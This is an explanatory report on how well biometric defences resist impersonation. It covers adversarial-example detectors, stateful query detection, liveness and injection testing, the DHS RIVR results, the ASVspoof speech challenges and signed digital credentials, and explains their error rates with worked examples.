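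Here h(x) is the list of numbers in the network's last hidden layer, and σ sets how quickly the influence of a training picture fades with distance. The detector flags a picture if its density is low. A second test from the same work runs the network many times while randomly switching off some of its units (dropout), and flags the picture if the outputs vary a lot.

The two tests together reached an AUC of 90% or more in some cases. The AUC is the chance that a detector rates a random altered picture as more suspicious than a random genuine one. A detector with a high AUC still may not be useful. For example, if it rates 10% of genuine pictures as more suspicious than every altered picture, and the other 90% as less suspicious than every altered picture, its AUC is 90%, but it can't catch any altered pictures without also flagging 10% of the genuine ones.

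*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) uses several layers of the network. In each layer, it finds the class whose average representation lies closest to the picture and calculates

(f(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ)

where f(x) is the picture's representation in that layer, μ is the average for the closest class, and the matrix Σ describes how representations normally vary around such averages. A deviation of 3 in a direction where pictures usually vary by 1 therefore counts as much as a deviation of 30 where they usually vary by 10. The detector combines the results from all layers into one score.

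These methods assume that a successful imitation produces unusual activations inside the network. Sabour's experiment had already given reason to doubt this, because most of its altered images had the same closest neighbours in the network's internal representation as the images they copied.

### Linking similar queries

An attacker who searches for an image that fools a classifier by repeatedly querying it usually submits thousands of nearly identical pictures. Each one may look harmless, but ordinary customers rarely send such a series. A stateful detector keeps a record of earlier queries and looks for new ones that resemble them too closely.

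*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) introduced the approach of comparing queries from the same account. According to *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023), a neural network converts each query into a list of numbers, and the detector calculates the query's average distance to the 50 most similar queries from that account. If the average is too small, the system bans the account. A ban does little to stop an attacker who has several accounts.

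*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) addressed this weakness with a single record for all accounts. Its detector first rounds the picture's colour values, which often removes tiny changes. It then writes the picture as one long row of numbers and slides a window along it. A one-way hash function turns the numbers in each window into a code that is impractical to reverse. The detector keeps 50 of these codes as the picture's fingerprint, always choosing them by the same rule.

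Blacklight treats a CIFAR-10 picture as a row of 3,072 numbers, in which a window of 20 numbers fits at 3,053 positions, each giving one code. Changing one number affects at most 20 of these codes, so on average it changes less than one of the 50 codes in the fingerprint. In its standard configuration, Blacklight flags a query if at least about half of its fingerprint matches that of an earlier query.

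Blacklight's designers tested it on digits, traffic signs and two sets of object photos, and allowed up to 100,000 queries per attack. It detected every attack, usually after two to six queries. When the system rejected all flagged queries, the attacks' success rate fell to 0%. Blacklight regularly clears its record of past queries to save space, for example once a day. Feng and colleagues cite the designers' estimate that even the fastest attack would take about three years if the attacker waited for each daily reset.

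Successive attack queries were 20 to 380 times closer together than random pairs of ordinary ImageNet photos. But random pairs are an easy comparison, because a real customer may send the same picture twice when a connection fails. This is one reason to reject the query instead of banning the account, as Li, Shan and colleagues recommend.

A looser definition of similarity catches more attackers but also flags more ordinary customers. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) derive upper limits on the detection rate for a broad class of these detectors and support them with experiments on several datasets.

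Stateful detection also depends on the attacker sending similar queries. The recent attacks on Amazon's face comparison service used about 100 deliberately different faces, and someone with a convincing face swap may need only one attempt.

### What happened when attackers knew about the detector

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers against three kinds of attacker. The first doesn't know there is a detector, the second knows everything about it, and the third knows the detection method but has neither the trained detector nor its exact training data. All the attacks tried to make the classifier output a chosen label, as impersonation attacks do, but they used images of digits and everyday objects instead of faces.

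The fully informed attacker defeated all ten detectors. Even against an attacker who didn't know about them, six did much worse than their designers had reported, because Carlini and Wagner used a stronger attack. The table shows four examples. The digits come from the MNIST dataset and the objects from CIFAR-10.

| What the detector examines | Attacker unaware of the detector | Fully informed attacker |
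|---|---|---|
| The picture, using a network trained on altered examples | Catches 98.5% on digits; on objects, 70% with 40% false alarms | Always succeeds on digits, with changes about 10% larger |
| The network's inner layers | Catches 81% on objects, with 28% false alarms | Defeats the detector with changes 34% larger |
| Density in the last hidden layer | Works on digits but not on objects | Defeats the detector on digits with changes 86% larger |
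| Variation under dropout | Catches 75% on digits and 95% on objects | Succeeds 98% of the time, with changes 80% larger on digits and about five times as large on objects |

The detector that examined inner layers had caught 99% of pictures from simpler attacks, so its good results depended on a weak test. The density detector failed on objects because the altered picture had a higher density than the original in 80% of cases. The dropout detector did best, and Carlini and Wagner considered it the only one of the ten they had not completely broken. But even changes five times as large remained invisible on the object photos.

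One apparent difference between genuine and altered pictures was an artifact of the MNIST dataset. MNIST digits sit in the middle of the picture, so the border pixels are almost always exactly black. Typical attacks changed these pixels slightly, and a detector picked this up. The difference disappeared on the object photos, which have no such border.

Carlini and Wagner also tried a general statistical test that compares whole sets of pictures, but it failed to distinguish 10,000 altered object photos from ordinary ones. That failure doesn't show that the total variation distance between the two sets was small, because the dropout detector caught 95% of altered object photos. The test may have measured the wrong features.

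Feng and colleagues evaluated four stateful detectors in the same way. One task used a network that recognises 307 celebrities, and each attack tried to make a slightly altered picture pass as another person, chosen at random. The table shows the success rates against Blacklight and PIHA, another detector that compares fingerprints of pictures. The adapted attacks allowed for the possibility that a detector was present, without assuming which one.

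| What the system returned | Blacklight, standard attack | Blacklight, adapted attack | PIHA, standard attack | PIHA, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | 0% | 100% | 39% | 97% |
| Decisions only, first method | 0% | 77% | 0% | 90% |
| Decisions only, second method | 0% | 93% | 0% | 100% |

This result is the most relevant to impersonation because the attacker needed a particular person's label and the detector stayed active throughout. Each attack was tested on only 100 pictures, but the differences are too large to be due to chance. Stricter Blacklight settings increased the number of queries the attacks needed but didn't stop them. On a malware detection task, five of the six adapted attacks succeeded against another stateful detector at least 97% of the time.

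The successful attacks on the face network needed about 7,000 to 32,000 queries on average. Feng and colleagues estimate that the extra queries the detectors made necessary would cost only $1 to $18 on commercial services. A limit on failed logins would still make that many queries impractical, but it would not protect a service that sells unlimited comparisons.

### Detectors built for faces and voices

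Most of these tests used images of digits and objects, so their percentages may not apply to faces. Kilany and Mahfouz list five detectors that researchers tested on face datasets. Two of the detectors feed values from inside a face recognition network into a second classifier, an approach similar to one that Carlini and Wagner defeated on images of objects.

Each of the five detectors was tested against one to three kinds of attack. The list gives neither false alarm rates nor results against attackers who knew about the detector, so we can't tell from it which detectors would work at a bank. One was tested on three attacks that Kilany and Mahfouz describe as obfuscation attacks, in which the attacker wants to avoid a match. A detector that catches these may not catch a picture designed to match Anna.

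They also describe a method that tries to repair suspicious pictures by removing the attacker's changes. It repairs only the pictures that its detector flags, because altering every genuine picture would cause more false rejections. It therefore can't help if the detector misses the attack.

For voices, the closest thing to an adaptive test is the experiment by Kassis and Hengartner, whose altered clones could get past published detectors of synthetic speech within six attempts. A stateful detector would have little evidence of such an attack, because it would have at most five earlier recordings, each containing a different phrase if the bank asked for a new one every time.

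### Why detection is almost as hard as correct classification

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that a detector that withstands all changes up to a size ε can be used to build a classifier that withstands all changes up to ε/2, without any new training data. The difference in difficulty between noticing that something is wrong with a picture and working out whom it really shows is therefore smaller than it seems.

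Suppose a detector protects Mark's portrait against every change of up to 4 units. The system labels the original "Mark", and for every version altered within that limit, it either gives the same label or raises an alarm. Mark submits a version he has changed by 2 units, and the system raises an alarm. The new classifier then searches all pictures within 2 units of this version for one that raises no alarm. It will find one, because the original portrait lies within that distance. Any picture it finds is at most 2 + 2 = 4 units from the original, so the system must label it "Mark", and the new classifier correctly returns that label.

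The proof also works in the other direction, so a classifier that withstands changes of ε/2 yields a detector that withstands changes of ε. The option to raise an alarm is therefore a real benefit, but it at most doubles the size of change a system can handle.

Tramèr used the result to check the claims made for 14 detectors. He estimated the share of pictures that each detector protected and compared it with the share that the best classifier known at the time protected against changes half as large. Twelve of the detectors implied a classifier far better than any that existed. The table includes three of the methods described above.

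| Detector | Pictures | Protected, according to the detector's results | Best classifier, changes half as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet | At least 67% | 54% |
| Density and dropout | CIFAR-10 | At least 43% | 36% |
| Distance from the closest class | CIFAR-10 | At least 81% | 59% |

It is much more likely that these detectors were weaker than they appeared than that the papers contained an unnoticed breakthrough, since stronger attacks later broke many of the detectors. But Tramèr had to treat results against particular attacks as if they covered every possible attack, which may be a broader claim than some of the papers were meant to make.

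The proof doesn't rule out good detectors. One might exist without giving anyone a usable classifier, because the search for a picture that raises no alarm could take impractically long. Tramèr argues that this is unlikely, because a lack of data seems to hold back robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power does.

The result also covers only limited changes to an existing picture, with the size of the change measured by a distance metric. It doesn't apply to patches measured by the area they cover, so it probably doesn't apply to printed eyeglass frames. The proof also doesn't cover impersonator examples, because they aren't made by changing an original picture.

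### Training the classifier on altered samples

The main alternative to a detector is adversarial training, in which engineers make the classifier itself harder to fool. During training, a program repeatedly alters the pictures to cause the largest possible error, and the engineers adjust the network to give the right label anyway:

minimise over θ the average of max L(θ, x + d, y), over all changes d with ‖d‖ ≤ ε

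Here θ is the network's weights, y is the correct label, and L measures the error. If x is Mark's portrait, the network learns to label it "Mark" even when he has altered it to pass as Anna.

Among defences tested by experiment rather than mathematical proof, Tramèr says only adversarial training has stood the test of time. Its protection is limited. In his comparison, the best CIFAR-10 classifier labelled 85% of pictures correctly when an attacker could change each colour value by up to 2 out of 255. This fell to 79% for changes of up to 4, 59% for up to 10 and 44% for up to 13. These figures date from about 2021 and count any wrong label as a success for the attacker. An impersonator, who needs one particular label, would succeed less often.

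Protection can also fail just beyond the limit used in training. Xu and colleagues tested a digit classifier trained to withstand pixel changes of up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they allowed changes of 0.4, its accuracy fell to 15%. Converting each pixel to black or white before classification raised accuracy to 94%, but the attacker didn't account for this step.

Adversarial training at least doubles the computation needed for training, according to Xu and colleagues, because a program has to generate new attacks during the process. Kilany and Mahfouz add that the trained networks remain vulnerable to other kinds of attack. Adversarial training, like any other improvement in labelling, also offers no protection against a photograph of Anna.

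## Tests of liveness and injection detection

A good photograph or face swap of a person should match that person, so a system needs evidence about where the picture came from to reject it. This evidence can come from traces in the recording, the user's response to a challenge, the camera or the identity document.

### Where the extra evidence comes from

Passive checks look for traces of a fake, such as the edge of a mask, the texture of printed paper or the glare of a screen, in a picture or video that the app has already recorded. They are convenient because the user doesn't have to do anything, but they rely only on the sample, so they can't separate fakes from genuine pictures once the two look alike.

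In an active check, the user has to do something, such as blink or turn their head. If the instruction is unpredictable, Mark can't answer it with an old recording of Anna. At the Authenticate 2026 conference, Stephanie Schuckers described a version that needs no deliberate movement, according to Biometric Update. The phone's screen shows a series of random shapes, and the camera records their reflections in the user's eyes. The software checks that the right shapes appear in the right order.

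Suppose the app chooses each of six shapes at random from a set of four. There are 4⁶ = 4,096 possible sequences, so a recording made during an earlier check has a 1 in 4,096 chance of containing the right one. Mark could instead use software that detects each shape as it appears and draws it into the fake eyes. If the app requires each reflection to appear within a fifth of a second, the software has to draw it in that time, with the right curvature and position as the head moves.

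Schuckers said the method "really raises the bar" for attackers. Without error rates, it's hard to know by how much. Glasses or a poor camera might hide the reflections in genuine users' eyes. Mark is sitting in front of the screen, so a live face swap that leaves his eyes unchanged might also keep their reflections.

Camera authentication addresses injection more directly. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has warned that common video-call platforms let someone substitute a virtual camera without the other participants noticing, according to Biometric Update's *DHS fears digital injection attacks, seeks solution to secure live video streams*. One remedy is to give the camera a secret key. For each check, the service sends a new random number, and the camera computes

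signature = Sign(secret key, frame, random number)

The service can verify the signature without knowing the secret key. If Mark replaces the frame after it is signed, the signature no longer matches, and the random number stops him from reusing an old signed frame. But a real camera pointed at a screen will sign its recording of a deepfake. Camera authentication therefore forces the attacker to show the fake to a real camera, and the system still needs presentation attack detection to catch it.

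Governments can sign documents in the same way. The chip in an electronic passport stores the holder's name and photo, which the issuing state has signed. If Mark replaces Anna's photo with his own, the signature check fails, however good the forgery looks.

### How testers count errors

ISO/IEC 30107-3, the international standard for testing presentation attack detection, defines two main error rates. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is calculated separately for each type of attack a:

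APCER(a) = attacks of type a classified as genuine / all attacks of type a

The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) covers genuine users:

BPCER = genuine presentations classified as attacks / all genuine presentations

The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is calculated separately for each type of attack because an average depends on how many attacks of each type the tester made. Suppose a laboratory tries 900 printed photos and 100 silicone masks, and the system accepts none of the photos but half the masks. The average is 5%, but an attacker who knows about the masks will get in half the time. Only the highest APCER, here 50%, shows how well the system resists an attacker who has found its weakness.

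Testers also group attacks by cost. Facephi, a face recognition supplier, describes three classes in the DHS tests. Class A covers printed photos and pictures on a screen, class B covers paper masks and videos on a screen, and class C covers attacks that need special equipment and significant investment.

An attack with a measured APCER of 0% may still work sometimes. An attack that works 3% of the time has about a 5% chance of failing 100 times in a row, since 0.97^100 is about 0.05. The APCER also leaves out the matching step. A mask that passes the liveness check but doesn't resemble Anna counts as an error, although it wouldn't let Mark in as her. The standard has a separate measure for complete systems, which counts only attacks that also match the victim.

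### What injection tests have to add

An injection test is harder to describe than a mask test, in which the tester holds a mask in front of the camera. For injection, the tester has to choose both the fake and the way it enters the system. CEN/TS 18099, a 2024 technical specification from the European standards body CEN, treats these as separate parts of an attack. ISO and IEC have been developing the corresponding international standard, ISO/IEC 25456.

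Testing each injection method separately matters because a system may block one and miss another. Chris Allgrove of Ingenium Biometrics distinguishes six methods, according to Biometric Update. Four use a false or modified capture device: software virtual cameras, hardware virtual cameras, external video capture cards and programs that simulate a phone. The other two replace the data after a real camera has captured it. A laboratory that tried five kinds of fake video with each method would have to test 30 combinations on both iPhones and Android phones.

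Allgrove also said in 2026 that injection detection and standards-based tests of it were still maturing (Biometric Update, *Biometric injection attacks, AI-powered fake IDs move the fraud prevention goalposts*), so buyers can't assume that a certificate for presentation attacks covers injection. Certification of ordinary performance is getting stricter. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group for login standards, now requires more test subjects at its second level of face verification and has lowered the permitted false acceptance and false rejection rates.

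### The Remote Identity Validation Rally

Independent tests of commercial products are rare. SAIC (2026), a contractor whose researchers work on DHS tests, blames the cost and the shortage of realistic data that suppliers haven't already seen. The largest recent exception is the Remote Identity Validation Rally (RIVR), which DHS held in 2025 at a test facility in Maryland. It separately tested how well products matched selfies to identity documents, detected forged documents and detected presentation attacks.

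DHS summarised the results in a webinar in September 2026. The figures come from Biometric Update's *DHS puts numbers behind RIVR-2, details new deepfake testing*. All are medians except the 99.99%, which DHS gave as an overall figure.

| Component | Genuine users who passed | Fraud detected |
|---|---|---|
| Matching a selfie to a document | 99% | 99.99% of impostors |
| Document validation | 79% | 87% of fraudulent documents |
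| Presentation attack detection | 96% | 53% of the most successful attack |

DHS also said that about one in four genuine users failed to complete the whole process. This is the rate expected if the three checks failed independently, since the share of users passing all three would be 0.99 × 0.96 × 0.79 = 0.75. Document validation causes most of these failures.

DHS tested systems from 16 suppliers with 1,632 volunteers, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. The matching result looks almost perfect, but the impostors in its more than 7.8 million attempts didn't try to look like anyone else. An impostor who can choose among stolen identities will presumably choose someone who looks like him, so he may succeed more often than the result suggests.

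The document results, published in early 2026, were poor. One of seven systems met the target for detecting fraud, and a different one met the stricter goal for accepting genuine documents, according to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*. At the median detection rate, a forger would get past one company's check 13% of the time. If the forger applied to five such companies and their errors were independent, the chance of getting past at least one would be 1 − 0.87⁵, or about 50%. Singal (2026) explains in *Inside DHS's RIVR* that DHS tests this software with smartphone images and with genuine and counterfeit documents. Software that receives only an image can't read a document's chip, so it has to judge the document by its appearance.

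Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* gives presentation attack results for six active and 12 passive systems. Eight of the passive systems met the target for genuine users, but only one met the target for attacks. Suppliers seem to have set most passive systems to avoid annoying customers. The table shows three of the best results.

| System | Attacks accepted | Genuine users refused |
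|---|---|---|
| Paravision, passive | 1.7% | Less than 0.5% |
| Idemia Public Security, active | 3.3% | 4.8% |
| An active system listed as PAD-A 2 | 0% | About 6% |

Suppose a bank has 100,000 applicants, 100 of whom are attackers, and all of them behave like the people in the test. PAD-A 2 would stop about two more attackers than the Paravision system but refuse about 5,500 more genuine applicants. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much a successful attacker can steal and whether the genuine applicants can try again.

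These three are far better than the typical system, which missed 47% of the most successful type of attack. DHS replaced company names with codes, but companies may reveal theirs. Those with good results have more reason to do so, so a buyer who sees only press releases will overestimate how well these systems generally perform. DHS plans to publish names by default from the third round.

### The planned deepfake tests

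The next round of RIVR adds harder selfies and regularly updated presentation attacks, and DHS will test deepfake detectors for the first time. The second-round document test counts a system error as a successful detection if the document is fraudulent and as a false rejection if it is genuine. A program that crashed on every document would be scored as detecting all the fraud and rejecting every genuine document, so neither rate is very informative on its own.

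For the deepfake test, each supplier will provide 1,000 images that its own detector catches but that others might miss. This is a good way to find differences between detectors, but it excludes fakes that fool all of them. DHS is also asking other organisations for fakes, which could fill part of this gap. Suppliers can separately have their document software tested on digitally generated or altered documents.

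*DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs* (Kimery, 2026) describes the expansion as an explicit response to these threats. For injection detection, an app must not only recognise fabricated images but also detect when data didn't come from its camera, even if the picture looks perfect. Applications for the deepfake and presentation attack tests are due to open in December 2026, and testing will continue into 2027.

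### Genuine users in the dark

RIVR showed that liveness checks refuse some genuine users under controlled conditions. *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* (Howard, Plesh and colleagues, 2026) measured how much worse the problem gets outside them. The DHS-funded study tested nine commercial passive systems on pictures of 634 paid volunteers taken with three phone models. The suppliers had set their systems to refuse 1% of genuine users. The last column counts the systems that refused less than 3% of genuine users on every phone.

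| Conditions | Median refused | Average refused | Systems below 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office lighting, with staff guiding the user | 0% | 4% | 7 of 9 |
| Automatic capture without staff | 2% | 8% | 4 of 9 |
| Low light, with staff guiding the user | 4% | 14% | 1 of 9 |

One system refused no users in office lighting, but in low light it refused 66% of users on an iPhone 14 and only 4% on a Samsung Galaxy S22. Across the experiment, the phone model affected the refusal rate almost as much as the supplier did. The effect of automatic capture is harder to interpret because the lamps in that part of the test also had a warmer colour and a different angle.

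Howard and colleagues didn't test any attacks, so their results can't show which systems are secure. They warn that an operator who gets too many complaints may loosen the settings, which would let in more attackers even in good light. A system that works in a dark bedroom is therefore valuable for security as well as convenience.

A system can also have an acceptable overall refusal rate while refusing one group far more often than others. If 10% of users are elderly and the system refuses 10% of them but only 1% of everyone else, the overall rate is 1.9%, which is below 3%. Paravision says DHS found higher error rates among older users for some active systems. This is plausible because active checks require users to follow instructions in time, but Paravision sells a passive system and benefits from the comparison. Howard and colleagues recorded their volunteers' age, race, sex and skin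 tone, but didn't report refusals by group. Facephi says its system showed no significant bias in a DHS test.

### Synthetic speech

ASVspoof is a series of public challenges for detectors of synthetic speech. The organisers' paper on the fifth challenge, *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024), reports that 54 participants submitted systems. The challenge used recordings of almost 2,000 people made on many different devices, whereas earlier rounds had mostly used studio recordings of about 100 people.

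To make the attacks harder, the organisers also had volunteers clone voices, try the clones on substitute detectors and speaker verification systems, and adjust their software to fool those systems more often. The final test contained 16 attacks that were absent from the training data. Seven of them also filtered the fake speech to mislead the detector, the speaker verification system or both. But nobody tuned the attacks against the participants' own detectors, so the test was easier than a fully adaptive attack would have been.

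Two detectors that had done well in earlier challenges had equal error rates of 29% and 36%. The best entry that used only the supplied training data had a rate of 8.61%. When participants could use other data and large pretrained speech models, the best rate was 2.59%.

An equal error rate assumes that someone has already found the right threshold. To test whether participants had done so, the organisers assumed that 5% of recordings are fake and that accepting a fake costs ten times as much as refusing a genuine speaker. This gives

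cost = 1.9 × share of genuine recordings refused + share of fakes accepted

The winning entry had a detection cost of only 0.075 at the best possible threshold, but 1.0 at the threshold the organisers had fixed in advance, where it accepted every recording, genuine or fake. Its scores ranked the recordings well but were all above the fixed threshold, because the team had scaled them from 0 to 1 instead of expressing the strength of the evidence in the standard way. The third-place entry had a detection cost of 0.094 at its best threshold and 0.138 at the fixed one.

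The organisers had encouraged scores on a standard scale but hadn't required them, so this wasn't really a failure to recognise fake speech. A bank could correct the scale with a representative collection of genuine and fake calls, but such a collection is difficult to get because voice clones made next month may come from software that doesn't exist yet.

Detectors often do much worse on unfamiliar data. *Spoofing-Aware Speaker Verification via Wavelet Prompt Tuning and Multi-Model Ensembles* (2026) reports a combined error score of 0.0375 on data from the collection used to train its system, and 0.40 on ASVspoof 5. The score covers accepted fakes, accepted strangers and refused genuine speakers, and lower is better. NIST's *GenAI*, which covers a new evaluation of deepfake detectors, says performance falls by 45% to 50% between academic tests and actual use. That estimate is only a rough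 guide because it covers such different systems, but the speech results also show a decline.

A later journal paper, also called *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2026), gives a fuller analysis and reports that many systems perform well but do worse against adversarial attacks. Several of the organisers also worked on a newer challenge, separate from the ASVspoof series, on recognising fake audio that has been altered by compression, noise and echo. *RADAR Challenge 2026* (Luong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that this challenge used more than 100,000 recordings in several languages and attracted 33 teams.

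### What a commissioned penetration test can establish

Laboratory tests use a fixed set of attacks, whereas in a penetration test a company hires people to look for any way in. Biometric Update's *Innovatrics strengthens biometric defenses with PAD, injection attack validation* describes a penetration test of a product from Innovatrics, a supplier of identity checks. A customer required independent proof that the product could withstand injection attacks, and the security company Citadelo spent 16 days trying to get past it.

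Citadelo had no access to the source code, internal design or confidential documentation. According to the companies, its team examined and altered the running app, replaced the camera feed and injected individual frames, but found no way past the face liveness check. The product is supposed to verify that video comes from the phone's physical camera.

A successful attack would have proved that the product had a weakness. A failure is weaker evidence, and how much weaker depends on how good the team was. Suppose a buyer thought beforehand that there was a 50% chance of an exploitable flaw, and that this team would find such a flaw in 16 days 60% of the time. After the failed attempt, the chance that a flaw exists is

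0.5 × 0.4 / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5) = 29%

If the team would have found a flaw only 20% of the time, the chance is still 44%. The result covers one product as it was during those 16 days. Another team might try a method that Citadelo didn't consider, and a later update to the app or the phone could make a new attack possible.

The published account also gives no refusal rate for genuine users. An app that rejected every video would have passed the same test. Innovatrics separately renewed a certificate for detecting presentation attacks, such as photos, masks and replayed videos. The laboratory CLR Labs awards the certificate after testing under ISO/IEC 30107-3 and a related security standard. It is useful evidence about known physical attacks, but it doesn't resolve the gaps in the injection test.

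### Signed credentials and the impostor who already has one

Suppliers have to update liveness checks whenever fakes improve. Digital signatures don't have this problem, because a more realistic picture of someone doesn't help an impostor forge their signature. Kimery (2026) reports in *Login.gov adds mobile driver’s licenses as AI fraud reshapes federal identity proofing* that the US government's shared login service is adding mobile driver's licences to its defences against fraud and deepfakes. A mobile licence is a signed digital document on the owner's phone. The phone also holds a secret key and uses it to answer a new challenge each time, so copying the document isn't enough to impersonate the owner.

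The signature proves that an authority issued this name and photo and that nobody has changed them. It doesn't prove that Anna is holding the phone, or that the authority gave the licence to the right person.

| What Mark uses | Liveness and injection detection | Signed credential |
|---|---|---|
| A face swap of Anna and a forged card | May detect the face swap | Exposes the forged card |
| His own face and a forged card with his photo | Doesn't help, because his face is live | Exposes the forged card |
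| A face swap of Anna and her unlocked phone | May detect the face swap | Doesn't help, because her licence is genuine |
| His own face and a licence issued to him in Anna's name | Doesn't help | Doesn't help |

The last case is the most serious because if Mark persuades the issuing office that he is Anna, the signature is valid, the photo matches his face and he passes every liveness check. The company in Murcia issued digital certificates after video calls, so anyone who deceived it would have received a genuine certificate under a false name. A credential issued remotely can be no more reliable than the document and liveness checks used to issue it.

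Signed credentials are still useful because Mark has to deceive one office that may check government records and see him in person, instead of choosing the weakest of many companies. If the office discovers the fraud, it can cancel the credential for every service that checks for cancellations. Until then, one successful deception may give him access to all of them. Comparing the two defences properly would require knowing the share of fraudulent applications that issuing offices approve, which neither RIVR nor ASVspoof measures.

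Signed credentials protect a service only if attackers can't avoid using them. Some customers have no suitable phone or document, so a company may still accept a photo of a plastic card. An attacker can claim to be one of those customers and face the usual document and liveness checks instead.
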